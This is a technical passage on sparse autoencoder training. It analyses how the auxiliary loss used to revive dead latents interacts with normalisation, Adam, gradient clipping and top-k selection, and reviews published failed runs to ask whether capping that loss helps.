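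The value of the auxiliary term does not show this growth. If the dead latents output nothing, the term equals $\alpha$ throughout training. At an FVU of 0.02, the main loss is 0.02 and the auxiliary term is about 0.03, so a plot of the total loss would mostly show the auxiliary term.

Other papers normalise differently. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, use $\alpha=0.1$. They write the main loss as a plain squared error and describe the auxiliary loss only in words, without mentioning normalisation. If the auxiliary loss is also a plain squared error, its relative weight stays at 0.1. Their widest SAE has an FVU of 0.074, at which $\alpha=1/32$ under the scheme of Gao and colleagues would give a relative weight of 0.42. In that case, the auxiliary loss would have less weight with $\alpha=0.1$ than with Gao and colleagues' smaller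 coefficient. Between 0.5% and 1% of Shin and Kim's latents were dead, but they did not vary $\alpha$, so we can't tell how much the coefficient contributed to that rate.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts. Their formula divides the main squared error by the number of dimensions, 1,536, but not the auxiliary one. If their code follows the formula, $\alpha=1/32$ gives the auxiliary squared error 48 times the weight of the main one.

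| | Main loss divided by | Auxiliary loss divided by | $\alpha$ | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Fixed constant | Current error | 1/32 | 0.31 at FVU 0.1 |
| Shin and Kim | Nothing | Not stated (nothing assumed) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 1,536 | Nothing | 1/32 | 48 |

O'Neill and colleagues found that the coefficient $\alpha$ had no significant effect on the final reconstruction loss. This evidence is direct but limited, because they don't give the values they tried and none of their SAEs had any dead latents at the end of training. AuxK is zero when no latent is dead, so any harm it did earlier could have faded by then. The result is therefore weak evidence about SAEs in which many latents stay dead.

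The pre-act loss for JumpReLU SAEs also depends on the scale of the activations. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for the SAELens library, recommends Anthropic's coefficient of $3\times10^{-6}$ and notes that Anthropic's settings assume normalised activations. Multiplying all activations and thresholds by 10 would increase the squared error 100-fold but the pre-act loss only 10-fold, so the relative weight of the pre-act loss would fall by a factor of 10. AuxK doesn't have this problem because it is also a squared error.

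### Normalising by token or by batch

An implementation can divide the auxiliary loss by each token's error or by the batch's average error. Both options may give the loss a similar average weight, but the choice determines which tokens the dead latents learn from.

Suppose two tokens have squared errors of 1.9 and 0.1, which average 1, and the dead latents' output is still small. With batch normalisation, both tokens have the weight $\alpha$, and the gradient on the dead latents' combined output is 4.4 times as long on the badly reconstructed token. With token normalisation, the weights are $0.53\,\alpha$ and $10\,\alpha$, and the gradient is 4.4 times as long on the well reconstructed token. Token normalisation therefore directs much of the training at tokens with little error left to reduce. Resampling instead favours badly reconstructed inputs, because it picks inputs in proportion to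 their squared loss.

Token normalisation also becomes unstable when a token's error is close to zero. If the reconstruction is exact and the dead latents output nothing, the normalised loss is $0/0$, which may have caused some of the NaNs in Gao and colleagues' large runs. Replacing NaNs with zero doesn't remove the very large but finite values that a tiny error can produce. The average error over a batch is much less likely to get that small.

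### Live latents and the shared bias

Detaching $e$ blocks the second route whatever the coefficient. Without detaching, the harm depends on the relative weight rather than on $\alpha$ alone. In the two-dimensional example used to explain detaching, a live latent whose correct value is 3 settles at 2.99 with a weight of $1/32$. With a weight of 1.56, which corresponds to an FVU of 0.02, it settles at 2.82, about 20 times as far from the correct value.

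The code also has to detach the error $e$ in the denominator, or live latents could lower the normalised loss by making the error larger. For example, if the dead latents' output $\hat e$ is perpendicular to $e$, the loss is $1+\|\hat e\|^2/\|e\|^2$, which falls as $\|e\|$ grows.

The bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ is harder to protect because it affects both the dead latents' pre-activations and the main reconstruction. When the bias is near its best value, the main gradient pulls it back roughly in proportion to its displacement, so a steady auxiliary pull shifts it by an amount roughly proportional to $\alpha$. In the synthetic runs of Simon and colleagues, the bias approached the mean at almost the same speed with and without AuxK, which suggests that the auxiliary pull is weak at the usual setting, at least in the direction of the mean.

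Some ways of writing the loss strengthen that pull. If an implementation adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the dead latents' output and a detached copy to the target, the two cancel in the value of the loss but not in its gradient, so gradient descent moves the bias along $e-\hat e$. Late in training the average error is close to zero, so on average the bias moves in the opposite direction to the dead latents' output, even though that output is never part of the real reconstruction. Detaching the bias everywhere in the auxiliary pass prevents this without changing the dead latents' own gradients.

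### Why Adam cancels much of the coefficient

A smaller coefficient might seem to move dead latents more slowly. With Adam, it mostly does not. Writing $\eta$ for the learning rate and bars for Adam's running averages of a weight's gradient $g$ and squared gradient $g^2$, each step changes the weight by

$$\eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A dead latent's encoder row, encoder bias and decoder column get gradient only from the auxiliary loss. Halving $\alpha$ halves both $\bar g$ and $\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}$, and the step stays the same. The latent also heads for the same solution, since multiplying a loss by a constant does not move its minimum.

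So the learning rate determines how fast long-dead latents move. EleutherAI's *sparsify* (2024), a training library that roughly follows the recipe of Gao and colleagues, makes its default learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges falls with width in the same way. In a dictionary 100 times as wide, dead latents would then move a tenth as far per step, even with the same $\alpha$.

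The cancellation fails when gradients are small enough for $\varepsilon$ to matter. Gao and colleagues warn that averaging over a large batch can make gradients this small, and they used $\varepsilon=6.25\times10^{-10}$ in many experiments. Suppose a dead latent's gradient is $3.2\times10^{-8}$ at $\alpha=1$, and so $10^{-9}$ at $\alpha=1/32$. With their $\varepsilon$, the smaller coefficient reduces the step from 0.98 to 0.62 times the learning rate. With the common default of $10^{-8}$, the step falls from 0.76 to 0.09 times the learning rate. Two groups that use the same coefficient could therefore revive latents at quite different speeds because of their choice of $\varepsilon$, which few papers discuss.

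The same arithmetic applies to the Kempner Institute's direct push on pre-activations. Its documentation suggests coefficients from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ and warns that too high a value could make the SAE invent features to satisfy the extra term. The code averages the push over the whole dictionary, so each latent's share shrinks as the width grows. If the average input on a coordinate is 1 and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the steps are as follows:

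| Latents | Coefficient | Step, relative to learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.86 |
| 16,384 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.38 |
| 1,048,576 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.09 |

In the narrow dictionary, cutting the coefficient to a tenth only reduces the speed to a little under half. The warning about high coefficients probably matters more for latents that fire occasionally, since their weights get gradients from both the main loss and the auxiliary loss.

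### When a latent dies or revives

The coefficient does affect a latent's own weights when the latent switches between live and dead, because Adam's running averages still include gradients from before the switch.

A latent that has just died has a large average squared gradient left over from the main loss. If the auxiliary gradient would be as large as the main one at $\alpha=1$, then at $\alpha=1/32$ the first auxiliary steps are about a thirtieth of the learning rate. With the common setting $\beta_2=0.999$, the old average takes about 6,900 steps to decay to the level of the squared auxiliary gradient. Until then, a small $\alpha$ slows revival, which is a disadvantage if many latents have just died and AuxK is meant to revive them quickly.

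The opposite happens when the latent fires again. Its average squared gradient is now small, and a main gradient arrives that may be much larger. Adam gives the new gradient a weight of 0.1 in the first average and 0.001 in the second, so under the same assumption the first step in the new direction is about

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.001+0.999\,\alpha^2}}$$

times the learning rate. This leaves out what remains of the auxiliary gradients in the first average.

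| $\alpha$ | Steps for the old average to decay after death | First step on revival, relative to learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 4,600 | 0.95 |
| 1/32 | 6,900 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 13,800 | 3.2 |

A weaker auxiliary loss thus makes the first step after revival larger, up to 3.2 times the learning rate, even though limiting the loss is supposed to make revival gentler. Such a step could silence the latent again or make it fire on tokens where it isn't useful.

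Lowering $\beta_2$ reduces both effects. The Alignment Forum post *BatchTopK* describes runs on GPT-2 small with $\beta_2=0.99$, a coefficient of $1/32$ and up to 512 dead latents per token. At that $\beta_2$, the old average decays to the auxiliary level in about 690 steps, and a latent's first step on revival can't exceed the learning rate. If the latent stops firing again, its weights drift a total of about 10 times the learning rate, compared with 32 times at $\beta_2=0.999$. However, Gao and colleagues found no major benefit from tuning Adam's $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, so the effect on the finished SAE may be small.

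They also evaluate the SAE using a running average of its weights, which keeps 99.9% of its previous value at each step. A single bad step therefore barely changes the averaged SAE at first. Averaging doesn't prevent bad steps, though, because training continues from the unaveraged weights.

Changing $\alpha$ during training has a temporary effect for the same reason. If a schedule suddenly cuts $\alpha$ to a tenth of its value, the updates to long-dead latents also shrink to a tenth, but they recover to about 70% of their former size after 4,600 training steps if $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Setting $\alpha$ to zero stops the auxiliary gradient permanently, unlike reducing it to a small constant.

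### Factors based on the number of dead latents

*FineScope* and *SynthSAEBench* reduce the auxiliary loss when fewer than $k_{\text{aux}}$ latents are dead. With $k_{\text{aux}}=512$, 64 dead latents give a factor of $64/512=0.125$. This makes sense, because AuxK would otherwise train those 64 to reconstruct the whole error with the full weight. But the factor reaches 1 at 512 dead latents and stays there. Google DeepMind's correction for ghost gradients, which multiplies the loss by the share of the dictionary that is dead, keeps rising for longer:

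| Dead latents out of 1,048,576 | Factor with $k_{\text{aux}}=512$ | Share of latents dead |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.00006 |
| 512 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.95 |

Both factors grow with the number of dead latents, so in a mass death they raise the auxiliary loss's weight on the shared bias rather than limit the loss.

A sudden rise in the number of dead latents also disturbs those that were already dead. Suppose the number jumps from 64 to more than 512, so that the factor rises eightfold, and the older latents' gradients are otherwise unchanged. Adam's average of the gradient adapts within a few dozen steps, but its average of the squared gradient takes thousands. After about 20 steps, the older latents therefore move at nearly five times the learning rate. In practice, the newly dead latents would take over part of the error, which would reduce this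 effect.

The dead-latent window also limits the auxiliary loss because it determines which latents the loss trains. The runs in *BatchTopK* flagged a latent as dead after it had not fired for 5 batches of 4,096 tokens, or 20,480 tokens. A working latent that fires at random once in 100,000 tokens has an 81% chance of not firing in that window. AuxK would therefore train it most of the time, and the auxiliary and reconstruction losses would both shape its weights. The argument that Adam cancels $\alpha$ no longer holds for such a latent, so a low coefficient helps protect what it has learned.

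Copying a window measured in steps from another run can accidentally make it much shorter if the new run uses smaller batches. At the batch size Gao and colleagues used, 76 steps cover 10 million tokens, but with batches of 4,096 tokens they cover only about 311,000.

### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping scales down the gradient of all parameters taken together when its length exceeds a set maximum. Gao and colleagues needed it to keep their GPT-4 runs stable at higher learning rates, but did not use it on GPT-2 small. Clipping substantially affected the loss they reached with a fixed amount of compute, though not the loss at convergence. They don't say whether AuxK contributed to the instability.

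Clipping can pass a problem from dead latents to live ones. The auxiliary gradient on dead latents' weights is perpendicular to the main gradient because the two involve different parameters. Suppose the main gradient has length 0.8, the auxiliary gradient has length 3 after multiplication by $\alpha$, and the limit is 1. The combined length is

$$\sqrt{0.8^2+3^2}\approx 3.10,$$

so clipping divides everything by 3.10. The main part shrinks from 0.8 to 0.26, although it was below the limit on its own. The auxiliary part is still 0.97. Detaching $e$ and $b_{\text{pre}}$ doesn't prevent this.

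Lowering $\alpha$ helps directly here because clipping happens before Adam rescales the gradients. If $\alpha$ were a tenth as large, the auxiliary gradient would have length 0.3 and the combined gradient 0.85, so nothing would be clipped. A low $\alpha$ therefore protects live latents from large auxiliary gradients, even though it barely slows the long-dead ones.

The harm from clipping depends on how long the auxiliary gradient stays large. If it spikes on a single batch, that batch loses about two thirds of its influence on the live latents. If it stays large for thousands of steps, Adam's averages shrink along with the clipped gradients, and the live latents' steps return to roughly their normal size. When the auxiliary gradient later disappears, the main gradients are about three times as large as the averages reflect. If those gradients are steady, the live latents would then move at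 up to 2.7 times the learning rate for a while.

Clipping the auxiliary gradient separately, before adding it to the main one, would avoid both effects. In the example, this would cut the auxiliary gradient's length from 3 to 1 and leave the main gradient's at 0.8. A shared limit can't do this because it scales the summed gradient as a whole, regardless of which loss made it too long.

### Places among the $k$

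In the main selection, a revived latent is chosen by the same rule as any other latent. One latent replaces another in the ordinary reconstruction, which does not involve $\alpha$.

Whether the exchange raises the error depends on how accurate the new latent's pre-activation is. Suppose the weakest selected latent has the value $t$ and correctly reconstructs a direction that no other latent covers. A revived latent with pre-activation $a>t$ and a decoder column $v$ of length one, perpendicular to the other latents' columns, takes its place. The squared error changes by

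$$t^2 + a^2 - 2a\,(e\cdot v).$$

The first term comes from losing the old latent, and the other two come from adding the new one. If AuxK has trained the new latent well, $a$ equals $e\cdot v$ and the change is $t^2-a^2$, which is negative, so the exchange improves the reconstruction. But if $t=0.9$, $a=1$ and $e\cdot v$ is only 0.5, the squared error rises by 0.81. The main loss will then lower the new latent's activation on such tokens, but the reconstruction is worse until it does.

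AuxK's target therefore gives some protection that a small coefficient can't. The pre-act loss and the Kempner term don't use the reconstruction error, so they can push a latent into the top $k$ on tokens where the reconstruction is missing nothing in its direction. The main loss then has to correct every such mistake.

$k_{\text{aux}}$ also affects whether dead latents displace live ones. If AuxK selects several dead latents with the same decoder column, they share the missing amount between them. Eight identical latents with $e\cdot v=2$ can each settle at 0.25, which is too low to enter the top $k$ in the example, whereas a single latent would reach 2 and enter. A large $k_{\text{aux}}$ can therefore prevent similar dead latents from displacing live ones, but the dead latents then stay dead. O'Neill and colleagues set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to $2k$, or 32 when $k=16$, while Gao and colleagues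 used 512 on GPT-2 small, including in their runs with $k=32$.

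## Reports of failed runs, and whether a cap helped

Several groups have described runs that failed with an auxiliary loss on, and their accounts give some evidence on whether a cap would have helped. A cap here means anything that keeps the auxiliary loss small relative to the main loss, such as a low coefficient, a ceiling on its value or a factor that shrinks it.

### Invalid values in large runs

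Gao and colleagues occasionally got NaNs in the AuxK loss and replaced them with zero. Any one of these NaNs could have destroyed a run, because a sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. A NaN loss gives NaN gradients, which make Adam's running averages permanently NaN, and the next update makes the weights NaN too. If the code clips all gradients together, their combined norm is also NaN, so clipping spreads the NaN to weights that the auxiliary loss doesn't affect.

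A low coefficient doesn't protect training from a NaN in the auxiliary loss, since NaN multiplied by 1/32 is still NaN. Dropping the auxiliary loss for that batch works, as long as the code also keeps the NaN out of the gradient calculation. Gao and colleagues don't describe a run without this safeguard, but a control is almost unnecessary because the problem follows from the arithmetic.

Their remark that training is not very sensitive to $\alpha$ or $k_{\text{aux}}$ is much less well supported, since they show no runs at different values. We therefore can't tell what range of values they mean, or whether they are referring to dead latents, reconstruction error or both.

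### An auxiliary output larger than the error

The SAEs in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* have 8,192 latents, with $k=128$. They reconstruct activations from the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, two models that process images and text together. AuxK with raw pre-activations gave an output about 7 to 14 times as large as the error.

Many small negative values are enough to cause this. Suppose AuxK selects 512 dead latents, each with a pre-activation of $-0.5$, and their decoder columns have length 1 and point in random directions. Their combined output has a length of about $0.5\sqrt{512}\approx 11$, which is within the reported range if the error has length 1. Softplus, which the paper also rejected, would have the same problem. It gives 0.69 at a pre-activation of zero, so 512 latents at zero would produce an output of length about 16.

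The paper does not define how it measured size. If the ratio compares lengths, even the smallest possible auxiliary loss is large. An output seven times as long as the error can get no closer to it than six error lengths, which happens when the two point the same way. With the loss normalised by the squared error,

$$\frac{\|e-\hat e\|^2}{\|e\|^2}\;\ge\;(7-1)^2=36,$$

which is 1.1 after multiplication by $\alpha=1/32$. At 14 times the length, the minimum is 169, or 5.3 after multiplication. Dead latents that output nothing would give only 0.03. At an FVU of 0.1 the main loss is 0.1 on the same scale, so the auxiliary term would be at least 11 times as large. If the ratio compares squared lengths instead, a sevenfold overshoot gives a minimum of only 0.085. The paper reports that the auxiliary term dominated the objective, which fits a ratio of lengths better.

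The leaky ReLU that fixed the problem multiplies negative values by 0.01, which shrinks the output from 11 to 0.11 in the example with 512 latents. It therefore caps what negative latents can output without changing the coefficient.

A lower coefficient would have reduced the pull on shared biases and the effect on clipped gradients, but under Adam the dead latents' decoder columns would have turned away from the error almost as fast.

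There is limited evidence that the leaky ReLU reduces dead latents. In a synthetic check, latents that stayed negative got some gradient with the leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. The paper doesn't report dead counts or reconstruction error before and after the change. One finished SAE had 8,156 of its 8,192 latents alive, and inserting it into Qwen3-VL-2B raised the model's prediction loss from 1.85 to 2.03. The paper has no matching run with ReLU or raw values, so we can't attribute the low dead count to the new activation.

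### An alignment loss that silenced latents

A different extra loss in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* did kill latents. It trains the SAE to respond in the same way to a phrase and to the part of the image that the phrase describes. When the researchers trained from scratch with a high weight on this alignment loss, 3,371 latents became inactive. Adding another loss that was supposed to spread activity across the dictionary did not help, but training on reconstruction first did:

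| Reconstruction training before the alignment loss | Dead latents |
|---|---|
| None | 3,371 (41%) |
| 2,000 steps | 1,927 (24%) |
| 6,000 steps | 142 (1.7%) |
| Full first stage | 56 (0.7%) |

The steady fall is good evidence that an extra loss can kill large numbers of latents if it acts before they have learned anything. The comparison varies the loss's start time but not its weight, so a lower weight might have worked as well as a later start. It also doesn't include reconstruction errors. The alignment loss acts directly on live latents' pre-activations, which AuxK affects only indirectly, so the result doesn't apply to AuxK.

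### Threshold learning in sign-aware gated SAEs

The only reported failure in which researchers deliberately lowered an auxiliary coefficient involves a different design, the gated SAE. In a gated SAE, one calculation (the gate) determines whether a latent fires, and another determines how strongly. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) let each latent take negative as well as positive values. A latent fires when its gate value is above a positive threshold or below a negative one, and the SAE learns both thresholds.

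Unlike AuxK, their auxiliary loss uses the gate values of all latents to reconstruct the whole activation, through a copy of the decoder that the loss does not update. The loss trains the gates, including those of working latents, but gives no gradient to a latent whose gate never crosses a threshold. To revive such latents, the training code resamples them every 12,500 steps.

In 17 of 24 runs, SAEs with 32,768 latents collapsed when trained on the residual stream of layer 18 of SmolLM3-3B. The paper counts a run as collapsed if its final $R^2$ (the share of variance explained, or one minus the FVU) is below 0.5, or if its reconstruction loss spends over 10% of later training at more than ten times its earlier level. The thresholds were frozen for the first 80,000 of 450,000 steps, and reconstruction broke down almost as soon as they were unfrozen. $R^2$ fell as low as $-4.3$, an error more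 than five times that of always predicting the mean.

To find the cause, Wieciech and colleagues trained 12 more SAEs, with one random seed and three sparsity levels per setting:

| Steps with frozen thresholds | Auxiliary coefficient | Collapsed | Worst $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | not given |
| 40,000 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | not given |
| 80,000 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | $-12.0$ |
| 80,000 | 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 0.44 |

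Cutting the coefficient to less than a third neither prevented nor delayed the collapse. In the runs with 80,000 frozen steps, it began within four steps of unfreezing at both coefficients.

The collapse was much milder at 0.3. The lower coefficient may have protected reconstruction, but the better result could also be luck, because results at this site vary a great deal by chance. In the original sweep, which had the same initial thresholds and frozen period, $R^2$ at the six strongest sparsity settings ranged from $-4.26$ to 0.94 with no clear pattern. Eight of those 18 runs reached at least 0.44, and three runs picked at random from the 18 would all do so about 7% of the time. Wieciech and colleagues don't report how many latents were dead in the 12 runs.

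Resetting the thresholds made a clearer difference. Resampling normally gives a dead latent a new direction but leaves its thresholds as they are. When the code also reset the thresholds, no run collapsed. Two comparisons match on width, initial thresholds and frozen period:

| Latents | Initial threshold | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.5 | 17 of 24 collapsed | 0 of 8 collapsed, 2 degraded |
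| 16,384 | 0.001 | 8 of 16 collapsed, 4 degraded | 24 of 24 stable |

These runs come from different stages of the project, and the saved histories of the wide runs with resets stop at 200,000 steps. The contrast is still strong, and it supports the diagnosis that the thresholds were the problem. Wieciech and colleagues leave a full test of width, initial threshold and resets to later work.

It is less certain how the resets help. Thresholds can't move while they are frozen, so resetting them to their starting values during the first 80,000 steps should change nothing. Yet runs without resets failed within a few steps of the thresholds being unfrozen, and the next resampling was not due for another 7,500 steps. The resets may therefore do more than correct drifted thresholds.

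The stable setting may leave more latents dead. On SmolLM3-3B, the 16,384-latent SAE with resets reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary gated SAE of the same width ($R^2$ lower by 0.002), but its share of dead latents was 10 percentage points higher. On the MLP outputs of Pythia-1B, lowering the initial threshold to 0.001 without resets raised the dead share from 0.8% to 27% and lowered $R^2$ from 0.741 to 0.715.

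Removing the auxiliary loss was worse. On the same Pythia-1B activations, 98% of latents died and $R^2$ fell to 0.353. Part of that fall comes from having fewer active latents, since these SAEs used only about two per token, compared with 64 in the normal version. Still, the auxiliary loss clearly can't be reduced without limit.

### The 43,000 deaths in a cosine-scored SAE

Naihin and Stambler used AuxK with $\alpha=1/32$ and $k_{\text{aux}}=2{,}048$ in two versions of an SAE. The version with separate exponents for the activation's length lost about 43,000 latents on layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, while the version with a shared exponent was stable.

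Small changes in the exponents have large effects on this layer because its activations have an average length of about 407. Raising a latent's exponent by 0.1 multiplies its pre-activation by $407^{0.1}\approx1.8$. At the learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, Adam can make that change in about 2,000 steps. A latent with an early lead can therefore soon have larger pre-activations than the others on most tokens.

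The 43,000 latents that appeared dead at step 5,500 may have stopped firing much earlier. The recipe uses batches of 2,048 tokens and a dead-latent window of 10 million tokens, so no latent could count as dead before about step 4,880. If the plotted count uses the same window, these latents had been silent since roughly step 600 and were counted as dead together because their windows ended at the same time. The early jump in the dead count on GPT-2 small arose partly in this way.

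On that reading, the latents stopped firing before the exponents could have diverged much. They might have started firing again, as they evidently did in the stable version, if other latents' exponents had not grown over the next 5,000 steps. This would be slow starvation rather than a cascade. A log of the step at which each latent last fired would settle the question.

When the latents died also affects whether AuxK could have played a role. If they stopped firing around step 600, AuxK cannot have killed them, because it had no flagged latents to train until thousands of steps later. If they died around step 5,500, AuxK had already been able to act for several hundred steps and might have contributed. The stable version doesn't rule this out, because AuxK does nothing when no latents are flagged and so may have been idle in that run. The missing control is an SAE with free exponents and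 no AuxK.

In either case, the dead share had reached its final level of 83% by step 10,000, and AuxK did not bring it down over the remaining 14,000 steps or so. Other encoders that Naihin and Stambler trained on the same layer for 50 million tokens, with the same AuxK settings, had very different outcomes:

| Encoder | Dead | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Shared exponent with offsets | 0.4% | 0.772 |
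| Shared exponent with offsets, rows of any length, output rescaled to the input's length | 20.0% | 0.740 |
| Separate exponents | 83.4% | 0.721 |
| One exponent, rows of any length | 93.2% | 0.614 |

With $\alpha$ fixed, the dead share ranged from under 1% to over 90% depending on how latents could gain an advantage over each other. Separate exponents are not always harmful, though. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, 20% of latents died with separate exponents and 41% with a single one. Naihin and Stambler say their fix has not yet been validated at scale.

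AuxK was irrelevant to one failed run, on layer 8 of Mistral-7B. All latents died because the encoder's initial scale was about ten times too large for the activations. The run lasted 5 million tokens, and AuxK acts only on latents that have been inactive for 10 million, so it could neither have caused the deaths nor prevented them. Matching the initial scale to the average length of the activations solved the problem.

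### Sweeps and caps that researchers have tried

These are the direct comparisons of different strengths or limits, including those from earlier sections:

| Source | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Different $\alpha$ and $k_{\text{aux}}$ in AuxK | "Generally not very sensitive", without figures |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Different $\alpha$ in AuxK | No significant effect on final reconstruction; no dead latents at the end |
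| Google DeepMind | Ghost loss multiplied by the share of dead latents | Became competitive with resampling |
| Google DeepMind | No scaling of the ghost loss to the main loss | Little effect |
| Google DeepMind | Exponential in the ghost loss capped at one | Occasional divergence stopped |
| *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* | Negative values in AuxK multiplied by 0.01 | Removed the oversized output |
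| Wieciech and colleagues | Gate loss coefficient cut from 1.0 to 0.3 | All runs still collapsed; worst $R^2$ rose from $-12.0$ to 0.44 |

None of these comparisons reports both dead latents and reconstruction error for AuxK at several coefficients in an SAE that still had many dead latents. No one seems to have published a test of AuxK with and without the factor based on the number of dead latents, or of a rule that holds AuxK below a fixed share of the main loss. The scaling in ghost gradients is similar to such a rule, but it keeps the auxiliary loss equal to the main loss instead of capping it, so it can increase the auxiliary loss as well as reduce it.

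### Whether a cap prevents cascades

The failures give little reason to expect that a cap would prevent a cascade. The sign-aware SAEs collapsed at both coefficients, and resetting the thresholds stopped the collapse. In the cosine-scored SAE, the auxiliary loss was already weak. At the final FVU of about 0.28, with Gao and colleagues' normalisation, $\alpha=1/32$ gives it about a ninth of the main loss's weight. Changing how latents compete prevented the deaths without changing that weight.

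A cap could worsen a mass death of latents by slowing their recovery. On synthetic data, AuxK at its usual strength prevented collateral death when outliers were moderately severe, but a much weaker version might act too late.

Published runs are weak evidence for this reading, because most groups copy the coefficient of $1/32$ and so nearly all runs have a fairly weak auxiliary loss. If a strong AuxK did set off cascades, we would rarely see it happen, because few runs use one. The sign-aware runs don't settle the question, since their loss trains all the gates and even the lower coefficient of 0.3 is not comparable with $1/32$ in AuxK. The evidence shows that cascades can happen despite a weak auxiliary loss, but it doesn't show that a strong one is safe.

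### Whether a cap protects reconstruction

The case for a cap is better here, at least when the auxiliary loss has grown out of proportion. Google DeepMind's changes to ghost gradients are the clearest examples. The factor for the share of dead latents and the capped exponential both limited how strongly the loss could affect training, but the capped exponential acted on the activations inside the loss, as the leaky ReLU did in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*. Limiting those activations prevents the oversized output, whereas a smaller coefficient only reduces its influence on the rest of the SAE.

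In runs where nothing has gone wrong, a lower coefficient has no demonstrated benefit.

In one of Naihin and Stambler's designs, latents take values only between 0 and 1, which they say makes the auxiliary gradients about a million times weaker. After 500 million tokens on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 4.3% of its latents were dead and it explained 76.7% of the variance, while the standard encoder had no dead latents and explained 77.0%. The encoders differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the auxiliary coefficient.

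A test of a cap would therefore have to measure both the share of dead latents and $R^2$, because one can improve while the other gets worse. On the Pythia-1B activations, at 64 active latents per token, 74% of an ordinary gated SAE's latents were dead, and its $R^2$ was 0.711. An AbsTopK SAE of the same width had no dead latents but a lower $R^2$ of 0.666.
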